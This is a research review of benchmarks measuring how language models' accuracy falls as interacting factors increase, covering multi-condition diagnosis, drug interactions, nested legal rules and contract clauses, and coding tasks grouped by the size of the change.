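| Product baseline, from the 84% | 84% | 71% | 59% | 50% |

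Success now falls far below the baseline. The comparison is still rough because the models that return the right number for simple cases are not always the same ones that return it for complex cases. Gemini alone gave at least 30% of the single-condition answers in the table.

Counting only correct diagnoses keeps the extra ones from affecting the result. If models had named each condition as often in a group of four as they did when it was the only one, they would have found 3.5 of the four on average, but they found 2.2. The success rate per condition therefore fell from 89% to 55%. This is a large load effect, though part of it reflects the greater ambiguity of merged records.

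Kesmen and colleagues tried to separate the two causes by building 168 matched pairs of patients across seven respiratory conditions. For example, one patient might have only bronchitis and the other both bronchitis and influenza. With the full record, GPT-5.6 named the shared condition in 85.7% of patients who had it alone and 77.4% of those who also had a second disease. A regression program trained on similar patients dropped from 96.4% to 92.9%. GPT-5.6 lost about five points more than the program, a difference small enough to be due to chance. When both worked from a shorter set of well-chosen findings, GPT-5.6 lost nine points more than the program, which is unlikely to be due to chance.

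A second disease seems to have made GPT-5.6 somewhat worse at recognizing the first, but this was not the main reason it failed two-condition cases. It named 78% of the conditions in those cases but got the exact pair for only 26% of the patients. For 38% of the patients, it listed three or more diagnoses, which made its answer wrong even if both real conditions were on the list.

### Interviews that follow the first symptom

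Models scored lower when they had to interview the patient than when they were given the full record, regardless of the number of conditions. Gemini's success rate on single-condition DDXPlus cases fell from 76% to 22%, and with three or more conditions no model exceeded 7% on either source. Models asked hardly any more questions when patients had more conditions.

The researchers used the matched respiratory patients again to test whether the models asked poor questions or misread the answers. GPT-5.6 and a decision tree, a program that picks each question based on the answers so far, chose questions from the same menu of 49. GPT-5.6 and the regression program then each made a diagnosis from both sets of answers.

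| Questions chosen by | Diagnosis made by | Exact set, one condition | Exact set, two conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | GPT-5.6 | 36% | 17% |
| GPT-5.6 | Regression | 74% | 46% |
| Decision tree | GPT-5.6 | 47% | 23% |
| Decision tree | Regression | 89% | 73% |

GPT-5.6 had trouble both choosing questions and identifying conditions from the answers. It asked 20 questions in nearly every interview, but they yielded less information than the tree's, which needed only seven or eight for a patient with two conditions. The regression identified far more pairs of conditions from GPT-5.6's interviews than GPT-5.6 did. The tree and the regression had both learned from patients simulated in the same way as the test patients, so their results show what was possible with this menu of questions, but are weak evidence of how a doctor would do.

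One reason for the poor questions is anchoring, the tendency to stick with a first impression. In another experiment, 195 simulated patients each had two equally severe conditions. GPT-5.6 interviewed each patient twice. One interview opened with three findings from the first condition, and the other with three findings from the second. GPT-5.6 named the condition that opened the interview 65% of the time and the other condition 32% of the time. Because each condition opened one of the two interviews, the difference cannot come from some diseases being easier to recognize. GPT-5.6 named both conditions in only 17% of interviews. Gemma-4, a smaller open model, showed the same pattern less strongly, at 58% and 41%.

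Starting an interview with three findings from one condition makes anchoring more likely than a normal consultation would. In the main interviews, which began with one complaint, four open models favoured the condition behind that complaint by about 16 points when they stopped asking questions. That estimate comes from 54 patients and is imprecise.

GPT-5.6 named the second condition in 51% of interviews when the opening included two symptoms that both conditions can cause, compared with 37% when only the first condition can cause them. But the share of interviews in which it named both conditions rose only from 27% to 32%, which could be due to chance. The shared symptoms therefore seem to have sometimes led it to name the second condition instead of the first.

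Asking more questions didn't solve the problem. GPT-5.6 usually stopped after about seven questions in the DDXPlus interviews. When the researchers made it ask 20, it found an average of only 1.9 of four conditions, and most of the diagnoses it added after its usual stopping point were wrong. Telling models how many conditions the patient had also failed to stop the decline.

### The single-answer gap

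Many diagnostic benchmarks would miss these failures because they require only one diagnosis. If the patient has several conditions, a model can earn full credit by naming any one of them. Kesmen and colleagues use the term "single-answer gap" for the difference between how often a model names at least one of the conditions and how often it names the complete set.

As conditions were added, models named at least one true condition more often, but exact answers fell almost to zero. In interviews, models named the right condition 70% of the time when there was only one, and named 32% of the conditions when there were four. If a model had an independent 32% chance of naming each of the four, it would name at least one in 79% of interviews and all four in 1%, and the actual results follow this pattern.

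The increase depends on letting the model give several answers. When the researchers asked Gemma-4 for only the most likely diagnosis, it named a true condition in 54%, 56%, 34% and 42% of cases with one, two, three and four conditions, respectively. These figures are imprecise because there were only 50 cases at each level, but they show no increase. Gemma-4 would still have scored 42% on four-condition patients in a single-answer test, although it named the exact set for none of the 200 such patients it interviewed in the main DDXPlus test. Its correct guesses were also disproportionately the condition behind the opening complaint. In patients with three conditions, that condition accounted for 82% of correct guesses, compared with 33% if the model had picked among the true conditions at random.

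### Drug lists with one interaction to find

*CLIMB* tests whether models can identify a patient's conditions, but not whether they know how one condition should change the treatment of another. Drug lists can test such interactions more directly, but the best-known attempt to make these lists more complex changed several things at once.

Blotske and colleagues wrote 750 scenarios, 250 for each of three tasks, and three pharmacists checked them. In the first task, the model judged whether a proposed severity rating for a pair of drugs was correct, and accuracy was 50–61%. In the second, it chose which of two drugs interacts with a third, and accuracy was 82–87%. In the third, it picked out the one interacting pair among four to six drugs, and accuracy was 69–80%.

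The shortest lists produced the worst results because the two-drug task asked for something harder. A model may know that two drugs interact without knowing whether the official advice is to monitor the patient or change the treatment. The drop from three drugs to longer lists is also difficult to interpret, because guessing works half the time in the three-drug task but at most one time in six on the longer lists. A standard correction for guessing is

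corrected accuracy = (accuracy − chance) ÷ (1 − chance)

For the longer lists, the table applies it with a one-in-six chance, which is correct for lists of four drugs, the most common length.

| Corrected accuracy | Two drugs | Three drugs | Four to six drugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 22% | 73% | 66% |
| MedGemma-27B | 0% | 70% | 76% |
| Llama 3 70B | 20% | 63% | 62% |

After the correction, performance shows no consistent decline on longer lists, which gives little support to Blotske and colleagues' conclusion that it generally fell as complexity increased. The paper also reports an accuracy of 81.5% for Llama on three drugs, with a confidence interval of 93.2% to 98.4%, so at least one of these numbers must be wrong. If the interval is right, Llama did get much worse on longer lists.

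Even a clear decline would have been weak evidence about the effect of interaction count, because the longer lists only added distractors. A test of interaction count would need lists of the same length with one, two or three dangerous pairs, and the model would have to find them all. The models are also old or small by the standards of late 2026. Ordinary pharmacy software is a simpler solution for known pairs, since it flags every interaction in its database.

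### Listing a patient's current drugs

A system that reviews a patient's drugs first has to identify them all. Pator (2026), in *Serialisation Strategy Matters*, tested this step alone. Five open models read the medication histories of 200 synthetic patients and listed the drugs each patient was still taking. Each patient was taking between one and 16 drugs, and drugs they had stopped taking served as distractors.

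Mistral-7B, a small model, listed 96% of current drugs for patients who took one and 24% for patients who took 11. At 96% per drug, it would list all 11 drugs for 64% of patients, which is the product baseline. Since it listed only 24% of these patients' drugs, it can have produced a complete list for at most 24% of them, so the interaction penalty is at least 40 points. Few patients probably took exactly 11 drugs, so the size of the penalty is uncertain. Llama 3.1 8B declined less, from nearly 100% to about 80% for patients on ten or more drugs.

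The larger Llama 3.3 70B remained nearly perfect up to 16 drugs. With the records in their original data format, its list was exactly right for 196 of the 200 patients. The load effect was therefore a limit of the small models, and a task like this one would no longer show it in a model of moderate size. BioMistral-7B, a medical version of Mistral, gave no usable answers.

The number of distractors seemed to matter much less than the number of current drugs. Histories ranged from 10 to more than 25 years, and longer histories did not lower the share of current drugs that the models found. Pator concludes that the small models struggled to write out a long list, since they could evidently find the relevant entries in a long record.

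How the records were presented also affected scores. Rewriting the records as sentences, with current drugs first, raised Mistral-7B's average score from 0.72 to 0.91, where 1 means a complete list with no errors. Llama 3.3 70B scored zero for 25 patients when the records were in date order. Most of its entries marked wrong in that format were correct drugs that the strict scoring rejected because a code was attached to the name.

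### Reviewing the drugs of kidney patients

Listing drugs doesn't require a model to consider how they interact. *Frontier Large Language Models for Comprehensive Medication Review in CKD Patients* (2026) describes a much harder test, in which five models reviewed the medications of 50 synthetic patients with chronic kidney disease (CKD). Each patient took 8 to 12 drugs. The researchers hid at least two problems in each case, which the models had to find without a list of what to look for.

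The models detected only 33% of the drug combinations that can raise potassium to dangerous levels, which can stop the heart. They noticed 11% of the problems with the timing of phosphate binders, drugs that patients must take with meals. Individual models missed between 22% and 48% of safety-critical problems. The models included GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so these failures are not confined to small or old systems.

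The study doesn't compare short drug lists with long ones, so it cannot show that the number of drugs caused the failures. The same models might miss a dangerous combination in a patient who takes only two drugs.

A related benchmark suggests that the open-ended search was a large part of the difficulty. *Boundary-stratified safety evaluation of large language models for clinical decision support* (Yeh, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested four of the same five models on 100 synthetic kidney patients, some of whom lacked a drug that would protect their kidneys. For two types of drug, the prompt gave the rules for who should receive them. The models found 97–100% of the omissions of these drugs, and no model missed more than one case for either type.

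These rules involve several factors. To recommend the drug finerenone, for example, a model had to check the patient's diabetes, kidney function, urine protein, potassium and existing treatment. The models could combine five facts about a patient when the prompt specified which facts mattered. Thirty of the patients lacked two drugs, but the models had so few misses overall that the second omission cannot have made these cases much harder.

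Yeh and colleagues attribute these near-perfect scores mainly to the models following the prompt. The results were very different where the prompt left out a rule. In 20 patients with kidney failure, the answer key called for starting a type of blood-pressure drug, although the guidelines make no recommendation on this. The models followed the key in between 10% and 85% of these cases. They gave a reason every time they left the drug out, such as the risk of high potassium, so these omissions were disagreements with the answer key rather than oversights. An evaluator who scored only the final recommendations would have counted these omissions as missed factors.

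## Tests with interacting legal rules and contract clauses

The models could apply the prescribing rules for the kidney patients one at a time. Legal rules are often harder to separate, because one clause can cancel another or change what its words mean.

### A cap, an exception and an amendment

Suppose a software supplier's contract with a retailer contains these terms:

- Clause 1: "Confidential Information" means any information about the retailer that is not public.
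- Clause 8: The supplier's liability cannot exceed £100,000.
- Clause 9: Clause 8 does not apply to losses from a leak of Confidential Information.
- Amendment, one year later: "Confidential Information" now means only documents that the retailer has marked as confidential.

The supplier then leaks an unmarked list of customers, and the retailer loses £2 million. Under the original contract, clause 9 would have lifted the cap, so the retailer could have recovered the full loss. Under the amended contract, the list is not Confidential Information, so the retailer can recover only £100,000.

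The amendment doesn't mention liability, and clause 9 doesn't mention the amendment. A system could summarize every term correctly and still answer £2 million if it overlooked that the new definition narrows the exception. The interaction order is three, since the answer depends on the cap, the exception and the new definition together.

This case alone would be a poor test, because a system that stopped reading at clause 8 would also answer £100,000. If the retailer had marked the list as confidential, the right answer would be £2 million, but that system would still answer £100,000. Only a system that combines all three terms gets both versions right.

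### Exceptions to exceptions

Statutes contain similar chains, in which a rule has an exception and the exception has its own exceptions. In *Confidently Wrong*, Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026) tested language models on 225 scenarios under four sets of rules. Two sets cover requirements for British citizenship, which an applicant can meet by any of several routes. The third is an invented law on spacecraft crews. It requires 500 flight hours and a pilot's licence, but exempts people aged 60 or over unless the mission is orbital. Anyone with at least 1,000 hours is exempt regardless. The fourth is an invented insurance policy for construction projects, with five levels of exception.

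The table shows the accuracy of the three models that answered all four sets. Where it gives two figures, the first is from March 2026 and the second from April.

| Rules | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citizenship: knowledge of life in the UK | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Citizenship: English language | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Spacecraft crews, three levels | 89.7%, then 98.5% | 91.2%, then 88.2% | 100% |
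| Construction insurance, five levels | 100% (April only) | 97.3% (April only) | 96.6%, then 100% |

The table is weak evidence for Simpson and colleagues' view that nested exceptions caused the failures. In April, both Claude models did better with five levels than with three. The rule sets also differ in subject and in the number of facts per case, and the models may have learned the real citizenship rules in training. The researchers planned a test with 66 insurance scenarios at five depths, but had not run it by July 2026.

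Comparing scenarios within the insurance policy is more informative. The small model GPT-4.1-mini got 46 of the 58 original scenarios right, but only five of the 11 that the researchers labelled as exception chains. If both figures come from the same run, it got 41 of the other 47 (87%) right. GPT-5.4 got ten of the 11 chains and 46 of the other 47 scenarios right, so chains were a serious problem only for the weaker model.

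All the errors in March were wrong refusals. Some models treated the exemption for experienced pilots as if it depended on age, and rejected a 25-year-old with 1,500 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 failed seven spacecraft scenarios on all ten attempts, so taking a vote among its answers would not have helped. By April it failed only one spacecraft scenario under the same model name.

Prompting Opus to check each exemption separately reduced wrong refusals from seven to four but led to 20 wrong approvals, which lowered accuracy to 65%. The comparison included only one such prompt, so a better one might avoid the trade-off.

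Some of the errors had little to do with chains. In March, GPT-5.4 wrongly refused an insurance claim on a project worth exactly £500 million, the value at which the last exception begins to apply. It answered correctly for an otherwise identical project worth £800 million, which requires the same chain. Opus repeatedly rejected a spacecraft applicant whose licence and 999 hours met the basic requirement without any exemption.

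### A study by the makers of a rival system

Simpson and colleagues have a commercial interest in these results. All three work for Aethis, which is developing a rule engine that the paper presents as a more reliable alternative to language models. The engine scored 100% on all four rule sets, but this shows little because the answer key uses the same formal rules as the engine. The lead author, who is not a lawyer, wrote the expected answers for the insurance scenarios, and no insurance specialist has checked them. However, the researchers publish their scenarios, and they withdrew an earlier finding they could not reproduce.

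They also tested the engine on nine tasks from LegalBench, a public set of legal questions. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, answers a separate question about each part of a legal rule, and the engine then combines the answers. Comparing this system with Sonnet alone shows how much Sonnet's performance improves when the engine does the combining. The percentages below pool the tasks in each group.

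| Type of task | Cases | Sonnet with the engine | Sonnet alone | Opus 4.7 alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three tasks with several legal requirements | 99 | 97.0% | 75.8% | 88.9% |
| Six tasks, mostly about a single clause | 850 | 94.6% | 93.6% | 93.1% |

The engine adds 21 points where there are several requirements to combine, and only one point elsewhere. This suggests that Sonnet had more difficulty combining the requirements than judging each one.

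The size of the gain is uncertain, though. The researchers chose the three tasks because they suited the engine, and had access to the test cases while refining its instructions. On one task, Sonnet did equally well with and without the engine. Opus 4.7 gained only about three points with the engine on hearsay, the rule that restricts the use of out-of-court statements as evidence.

GPT-5.4 is not in the table because the prompt format distorted its results. In one single-clause task, it answered "yes" to 304 of 308 questions. A simpler prompt raised its accuracy on half of those questions from 54% to 93%.

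### Five rules in different arrangements

In *RuleWeaver*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) kept the number of relevant rules constant and varied how those rules depended on one another. They began with 200 simple if-then rules from government reports, how-to guides, contracts and book summaries. A language model expanded each rule in five rounds, adding conditions, exceptions, conflicts or requirements that nothing could override. The average rule grew from 18 words to 71.

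To build a scenario, the model took five of these rules and planned which conclusions would feed into which later steps. It then wrote a story containing the facts that trigger each rule. The test has 96 scenarios, averaging 753 words. Each tested model receives the story, a question and 200 rules, 195 of which are distractors. Another AI model scores each answer out of 100, with separate marks for the reasoning and the conclusion.

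The test covered eleven models, with reasoning turned off or set low where possible. The highest average was 53.8, which GPT-5.5 scored on scenarios whose rules all came from one type of source. Average scores across the models fell from 68.1 when the longest chain had two steps to 40.0 with three steps and 31.2 with four. The number of relevant rules can't explain this decline, because it was always five.

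The researchers also calculated rank correlations, which run from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning that two quantities show no tendency to rise or fall together. The correlation with score was −0.29 for the length of the longest chain, −0.22 for the number of rules that relied on an earlier conclusion, and −0.01 for the number of steps that fed into several others. This suggests that the kind of complexity matters and that long chains are harder than branching ones.

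With only 96 scenarios, each correlation could easily be off by 0.2 in either direction. The first two also overlap heavily. Scenarios with two-step chains and scenarios where no rule relied on another have the same average score, 68.1, so they are probably the same scenarios.

The scoring may exaggerate the effect of chain length. Eighteen of the 100 marks are for following the planned dependencies, and a model gets all or none of them. A longer chain gives it more chances to lose those marks, even if its final answer is right.

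The models had trouble both finding the rules and using them. On average they cited about 59% of the relevant rules. If they had found each rule independently at that rate, they would have cited all five in 7% of answers, but they did so in about 28%. Differences between models and between scenarios probably account for some of the gap. Even when the models cited all five rules, they mishandled an exception or conflict 57% of the time and failed to connect the steps properly 75% of the time.

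In one of the failures, the model simply reversed a rule. Under this rule, unpaid fees earn interest unless there is a written agreement to delay payment. The scenario includes only an email promising to draft such an agreement, so interest is due. The model correctly found that there was no agreement but concluded that no interest was due.

Distractor rules lowered scores, but they explain only part of the difficulty. MiniMax-M2.7 scored 25.4 with all 200 rules and only 40.5 with just the five it needed.

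### Comparing a case with a precedent

Lawyers in common-law countries often argue that an earlier decision should not apply because the facts were different. *Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter* (Zhang, Gray and colleagues, 2026) turns this kind of argument into three tasks about trade secrets. Each task has 253 pairs of cases. A case is a list of four facts, such as whether the company had security measures, and each fact favours one side or the other.

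The first task is to list the differences that could weaken the comparison, and all six models got it right every time. The second is to judge whether one given difference is significant. A lawyer can emphasize a difference if it supports a legal point that nothing in the other case supports. The opponent can play the difference down if it helps to establish a point that the other case supports in a different way. The model has to trace these connections through a diagram in which a strong opposing fact can cancel a weak link. The five models that reasoned before answering scored 65–92% on this task and 11–34% on the third, which is to find every significant difference.

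All three tasks involve the same number of factors, so the collapse in performance does not show the effect of adding more. The first task requires only a comparison of two lists, whereas the second adds the diagram and a new set of rules. The third repeats the second task's judgement for each difference and accepts only a complete answer. The drop between the first two tasks therefore shows that a different kind of reasoning is harder.

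The drop between the second and third tasks could come from errors accumulating across differences. The table gives each model's product baseline, calculated from its accuracy in the second task, for four differences, which is the number in one of the paper's examples.

| Model | One difference judged correctly | Product baseline for four differences | Third task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92% | 72% | 23% |
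| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86% | 54% | 22% |
| Qwen3 with reasoning | 79% | 38% | 34% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 77% | 35% | 23% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 65% | 18% | 11% |

Accumulated errors could explain nearly all of Qwen3's drop, but not GPT-5's. Two cases with four facts each can differ in at most eight ways, and GPT-5 would still be expected to judge eight differences correctly 52% of the time. Finding the differences is unlikely to be the problem, since GPT-5 found them all in the first task. However, a program generated the cases to suit each task, so the differences in the third task may have been harder to judge. Repeating the third task with two, four and eight facts per case would test the effect of factor count.

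### Flaws planted in real contracts

Tests on whole contracts are closer to a lawyer's work, but they offer less control over complexity. *Better Call CLAUSE* (Roy Choudhury, Chandramouli and colleagues, 2025) used an AI model to plant nearly 24,000 flaws in about 7,500 American contracts. Five of the ten types of flaw conflict with another part of the contract, and the other five conflict with the law. The study then tested whether models could tell if a contract contained a flaw.

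The models did about as well as guessing, or worse. On one of the two collections of contracts, Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged over 90% of the altered contracts, but its accuracy was only 47–50% because it also flagged nearly all the unaltered ones. GPT-4o-mini was right only 32–36% of the time. Some of the false alarms may be real flaws, since the benchmark treats the original contracts as flawless.

Models detected flaws that conflict with another clause about as accurately as flaws that conflict with the law, and often slightly more accurately. This suggests that comparing clauses is not the main difficulty, but the evidence is weak because checking a clause against the law requires outside knowledge, and a model that flags nearly everything will score similarly on any type of flaw.

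The altered contracts contain about three flaws on average, but a model needs to notice only one to answer "yes". The flaws are also separate. Roy Choudhury and colleagues leave interacting flaws, such as an ambiguous definition that causes an inconsistency elsewhere, to future work. The four models they tested are old or small by the standards of late 2026.

### Ten insurance contracts

Newer models did better in *A Benchmark for Gap and Overlap Analysis* (Mridul, Kapa and Seneviratne, 2026). The researchers wrote 58 scenarios and asked whether each of ten life-insurance contracts would cover the claim, deny it, or not apply. In one scenario, the insured person dies by suicide 13 months after the policy begins. One contract excludes suicide for the first 12 months and the other nine for 24, so the answer depends on the contract.

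Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 87.8% of the 580 answers right, ChatGPT-5.3 got 72.9%, and Gemini 3 got 65.2%. In over three-quarters of the errors, the right label was "not applicable". The models often chose "denied" when a contract had no clause on the subject, for example, when the request was for a loan from a policy that doesn't mention loans.

The distinction between "denied" and "not applicable" rarely matters to a customer, who gets nothing either way. Counting them as the same answer would raise average accuracy from 75% to at least 87%, so much of the apparent difficulty comes from the labels rather than the clauses.

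The results give some evidence that complexity mattered. The three most complex contracts were all among the five that caused the most errors for Claude and for ChatGPT, but only one of the three was among Gemini's top five. These contracts also cover unusual products, such as a joint policy for two people, so their clauses may be less familiar as well as more numerous. Claude may also have had an advantage, because Mridul and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to draft the contracts.

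### The missing experiment

A brief search found no study that varied the number of interacting clauses or amendments while keeping contract length constant. Some tests examine clauses individually, and *ContractEval* (2025) does this with 19 models.

Some models that judge individual legal requirements well make more mistakes when they have to combine them, especially, it seems, when one conclusion depends on another. The existing evidence doesn't show how much performance drops with each added clause, or whether the newest models still have the problem. GPT-5.4 made almost no errors on the longest chains of exceptions, and the poor results on precedents and planted flaws come from older models.

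An evaluator could test the effect of interacting clauses directly with the contract at the start of this section. They could replace its amendment with one that has the same number of clauses and words but redefines "Business Day", a term that has no bearing on the leak. Only the original version would require the system to combine the amendment with the exception. Repeating the comparison with two or three relevant amendments, and irrelevant ones as controls, would show how success changes as interactions are added.

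## Software benchmark results broken down by size of change

A small edit to a program can change what distant parts of it do, much as the amendment changed the effect of clause 9.

### A price, a page and a cache

Suppose an online shop has a function that returns a product's price in pounds, such as 4.99. To avoid rounding errors, a programmer changes it to return whole pence, 499. The checkout page, in a second file, calls this function and would now charge £499, so the programmer has to make the page divide by 100. A third file contains a cache, which saves recent prices to avoid looking them up again. The cache still holds 4.99, and the updated page would divide that by 100 and charge the customer 5p, so the programmer also has to clear the cache.

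Each of the three edits might take one line. An AI agent that forgot the cache would still pass any test that starts with an empty one. Renaming the function might mean editing 30 files, but every edit would be the same, and a text search would find every place to make it. The rename would still rank as far more complex by number of files or lines changed.

*SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026) describes a task to write a method that runs a piece of code once and returns the saved result on later calls. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a method that ran the code again on every call, and it failed the relevant test on all three attempts. Claude Opus 4.7 solved the task.

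### Regrouping by number of files

Coding benchmarks usually include a reference fix for each task. Anyone who has these fixes and a model's result on each task can group the tasks by the number of files, functions or lines changed, then calculate the success rate in each group. This requires no new runs, and anyone can reweight the groups' success rates to estimate the score on a different mix of tasks. But each group contains different tasks, so a lower success rate among large changes doesn't show that size caused it.

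Counts of changed files also need to exclude extra files, such as generated bundles. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026), a study of performance fixes, ignores these files when judging a fix's scope.

*MobileDev-Bench* (Fakorede, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2026) contains 407 tasks from 19 mobile apps. The median reference fix changes five files. Four models attempted the tasks with and without a list of the files that the reference fix changes. Without the list, they had to choose which files to edit. The table gives the range of success rates across the four models.

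| Files in reference fix | 1 | 2–3 | 4–5 | 6–10 | 11 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of tasks | 71 | 89 | 52 | 70 | 125 |
| Model chooses the files | 12.7–15.5% | 2.2–4.5% | 0–3.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Model receives the list | 9.9–25.4% | 0–3.4% | 0–3.8% | 0–3.0% | 0% |

Success rates drop steeply after one file, but no more steeply than the product baseline. If each file were a separate problem of the same difficulty, a model that succeeds on 15.5% of single-file tasks would succeed on 2.4% of two-file tasks and 0.4% of three-file tasks. The results therefore show no sign of an interaction penalty, though one would be very hard to detect at success rates this low. The baseline is also crude, because failures on files in the same fix probably occur together.

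Finding the right files was only part of the difficulty. Even when models were given the list of files to edit, they edited on average only 8–35% of them when a change required 11 or more. Two of the four models did worse overall with the list than without it. Fakorede and colleagues attribute this to unnecessary edits, but models with the list also had only one attempt at a patch, while those without it could produce several and submit the best.

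GPT-5.2 solved 3.2% of all the mobile tasks when it had to choose the files. If the tasks were reweighted to match SWE-bench Verified, where 86% of fixes change one file, it would have solved about 14%, assuming the other fixes change two or three. *SWE-EVO* (Le, Pham and colleagues, 2025) lists its actual score on SWE-bench Verified as 72.8%, so file counts explain only a small part of the gap between the two benchmarks. The mobile tasks also involve different programming languages, and the models attempted them with little or no extended reasoning and without a terminal to run the code.

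*SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar decline for models available in September 2025. Success fell sharply as tasks involved more files, and the gap between the strongest models and the rest widened beyond three files. GPT-5 solved 25.9% of all tasks and Claude Opus 4.1 solved 22.7%. Both stayed above 10% on tasks with ten or more files, while open models fell to nearly zero. Only 20 to 30 tasks were that large, so 10% represents two or three tasks.

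The decline may have been steeper because each attempt ended after 50 turns or $2 of computing, limits that larger changes probably reach sooner. In nearly three-quarters of its failures, GPT-5 never submitted a patch. It scored 41.8% in the study's main results, where the $2 limit is not mentioned. Coding models have improved greatly since then, so all these scores are out of date. A brief search found no newer breakdown by file count.

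### The size of the agent's own patch

Success rates also vary widely with patch size on SWE-bench Verified. Bahrami, Kimura and colleagues (2026), in *Kozuchi Agent*, tested a repair agent built on a small open model. The agent solved 374 of the 500 tasks. It succeeded 81.7% of the time when its patch changed one to four lines, and 41.7% when its patch changed more than 100.

These figures measure the size of the agent's patch, which may be much larger than the task required. An agent that misunderstands a one-line bug can rewrite half a file. *Understanding Automated Program Repair Agents Through the Lens of Traceability* (2025) reports that programmers' fixes averaged about 38 changed lines, while patches by one open-ended agent averaged between 101 and 246.

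*TensorBench* (2026), another coding benchmark, shows why the cause is hard to identify. For nearly every agent, failed patches were larger than successful ones. Codex 5.3 made 2.6 times as many edits in its failed runs as in its successful ones, which suggests it kept revising work that wasn't succeeding. Qwen3 made about the same number of edits either way, so its failed tasks may have needed larger changes.

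Bahrami and colleagues found that patch size accounts for only about 4% of the variation in success. Its effect was no longer statistically significant once they adjusted for whether other AI systems had solved the same task, so patch size adds little information about a task's difficulty beyond other systems' results. Complexity could still affect success, because the adjustment would also remove its effect if complex tasks are hard for every system.

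### Partial and complete fixes

The tasks in SWE-EVO are much larger. Each of the 48 tasks asks an agent to turn one release of a Python project into the next, using the release notes and the discussions they link to. The average reference solution changes 21 files and 611 lines. An agent resolves a task only if every test passes.

Le and colleagues also calculate a "Fix Rate", which gives partial credit. It is the share of initially failing tests that the agent makes pass, but it falls to zero if the agent breaks anything that worked before. GPT-5.4, run with the agent program SWE-agent, resolved 25% of the tasks and had a Fix Rate of 34%. Its average Fix Rate on the tasks it didn't resolve was therefore 12%. On those tasks, the model may have completed little of the work, or completed much of it but broken something else.

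The paper's summary gives 25% as the best result, but its results table lists 39.6% for GLM-4.7 with SWE-agent. The same model resolved only 4.2% with a different agent program, so the scores depend heavily on the software around the model.

The number of pull requests in a release is probably a better count of factors than the number of files, because each request usually adds one feature or fixes one bug. Tasks that no system resolved combined an average of 14.8 pull requests, compared with 1.7 for the easiest group. Such a difference could arise even if every request were equally difficult. If an agent had an independent 90% chance of completing each request, it would complete a release of two requests 81% of the time and a release of 15 only 21% of the time.

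### What else changes with size

Larger changes may come with less guidance for each line of code. According to *SWE-Proof*, fixes in its sample of SWE-bench Pro change 146 lines on average, ten times as many as in SWE-bench Verified, but the task descriptions contain no more information about what the code should do.

When Deng and colleagues removed the written requirements and the names of new functions from their tasks, GPT-5's success rate fell from 25.9% to 8.4%. Part of that drop came from tests that reject correct solutions with different names. A larger fix probably introduces more names that an agent would have to guess. The effect was smaller in SWE-EVO, where removing the linked discussions lowered GPT-5's score with SWE-agent from 20.8% to 16.7%, a difference of two tasks.

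Larger changes also tend to have more tests to pass. A SWE-EVO task has 874 tests on average. If a patch had an independent 99.9% chance of passing each one, it would pass all of them only 42% of the time. Real tests overlap in what they check, so the actual effect of the number of tests must be smaller.

Large and small changes can also differ in project or type of work. The average fix in MobileDev-Bench changes about 28 files in one app and a single file in another. In SWE-bench Pro, every model solved fewer than 10% of the tasks from some projects, while some models solved more than half from others. Kim and colleagues found that new features required changes of 187 lines on average, compared with 82 for bug fixes, and that every model did worse on the features. A breakdown by size would therefore include any difficulty that comes from designing something new.

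Shayanfar, Gallaba and Hassan (2026), in *Choosing Coding-Agent Benchmarks for Practice*, measured dependencies more directly. They analysed 14,922 attempts at 2,487 tasks from five benchmarks. One of their measures was the share of a project's import links (where one file uses code from another) that lead to the files being changed. Agents tended to fail more often when this share was high. On a scale from 0 to 1, the strength of this association ranged from 0.14 to 0.22 across the six agents. Failure was more strongly associated with how evenly a change was spread across files, at 0.23 to 0.35. The study did not adjust for project or benchmark, so neither association isolates the effect of dependencies.

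Many large changes are repetitive. In the 70 SWE Atlas tasks that involve reorganizing code, success fell as the reference fix grew, then rose slightly for fixes longer than 571 lines. Many of the largest tasks were mass renames. The best model still failed to edit some of the required files in a meaningful share of attempts, so repetitive changes can fail because they are incomplete.

The number of files a fix changes can predict failure even when the agent doesn't have to write the fix. In *Multi-SWT-Bench* (2026), agents write a test that reproduces a bug, and the benchmark uses someone else's fix only to check the test. Agents did worse in most programming languages when that fix changed several files, but its length made no consistent difference. Bugs that require changes to several files are probably harder to understand.

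### Keeping the task the same

To isolate the effect of dependencies, an evaluator could write several versions of a task in the same project, each requiring three one-line edits in three files, with equally detailed descriptions and the same number of tests. The first version would contain three unrelated fixes. The second would contain linked edits to the price function and the checkout page, plus one unrelated fix. The third would contain linked edits to the price function, the checkout page and the cache. If the individual edits were equally hard, lower success on the versions with more dependencies would be evidence that dependencies cause failures. Testing each edit with the other two already in place would give the individual success rates, which can be multiplied to get the product baseline.

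In an experiment fairly close to this, Li and colleagues rearranged projects without changing the requested repair. But they added both decoy files and longer chains of links, so the drop in success combines the effects of distractors and dependencies.

*WideSWE* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) kept the tasks the same and varied how much of each one the agent handled at once. Each task requires changes to two or three repositories, which are separately stored projects. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted 89 tasks with all the repositories together, then again with a separate run for each repository and the same prompt. The second row of the table counts a task as solved only if every separate run succeeded, which makes it a rough product baseline.

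| | Bug fixes (29) | New features (60) | All tasks (89) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repositories together | 34.5% | 43.3% | 40.4% |
| Repositories separately | 44.8% | 31.7% | 36.0% |

Overall, there was no interaction penalty. The agent solved twelve tasks only when it worked on the repositories together and eight only when it worked on them separately, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Bug fixes and features showed opposite results, but the gap for bug fixes was only three tasks.

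The runs suggest that two effects partly cancelled out. Working on all the repositories together led the agent to miss necessary repairs. In one task, it recognized that two repositories needed repairs but stopped after fixing one. Separate runs fixed a repository 60% of the time when the joint run had wrongly left it untouched, but only 9% of the time when the joint run had tried and failed to fix it.

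Separate runs hid the dependencies between repositories. In one task, the agent made wrong assumptions about code in the other repository and wrote incompatible code. In the joint run, it could read the other repository's code and match it. Splitting the work also used about three times as many requests to the model.

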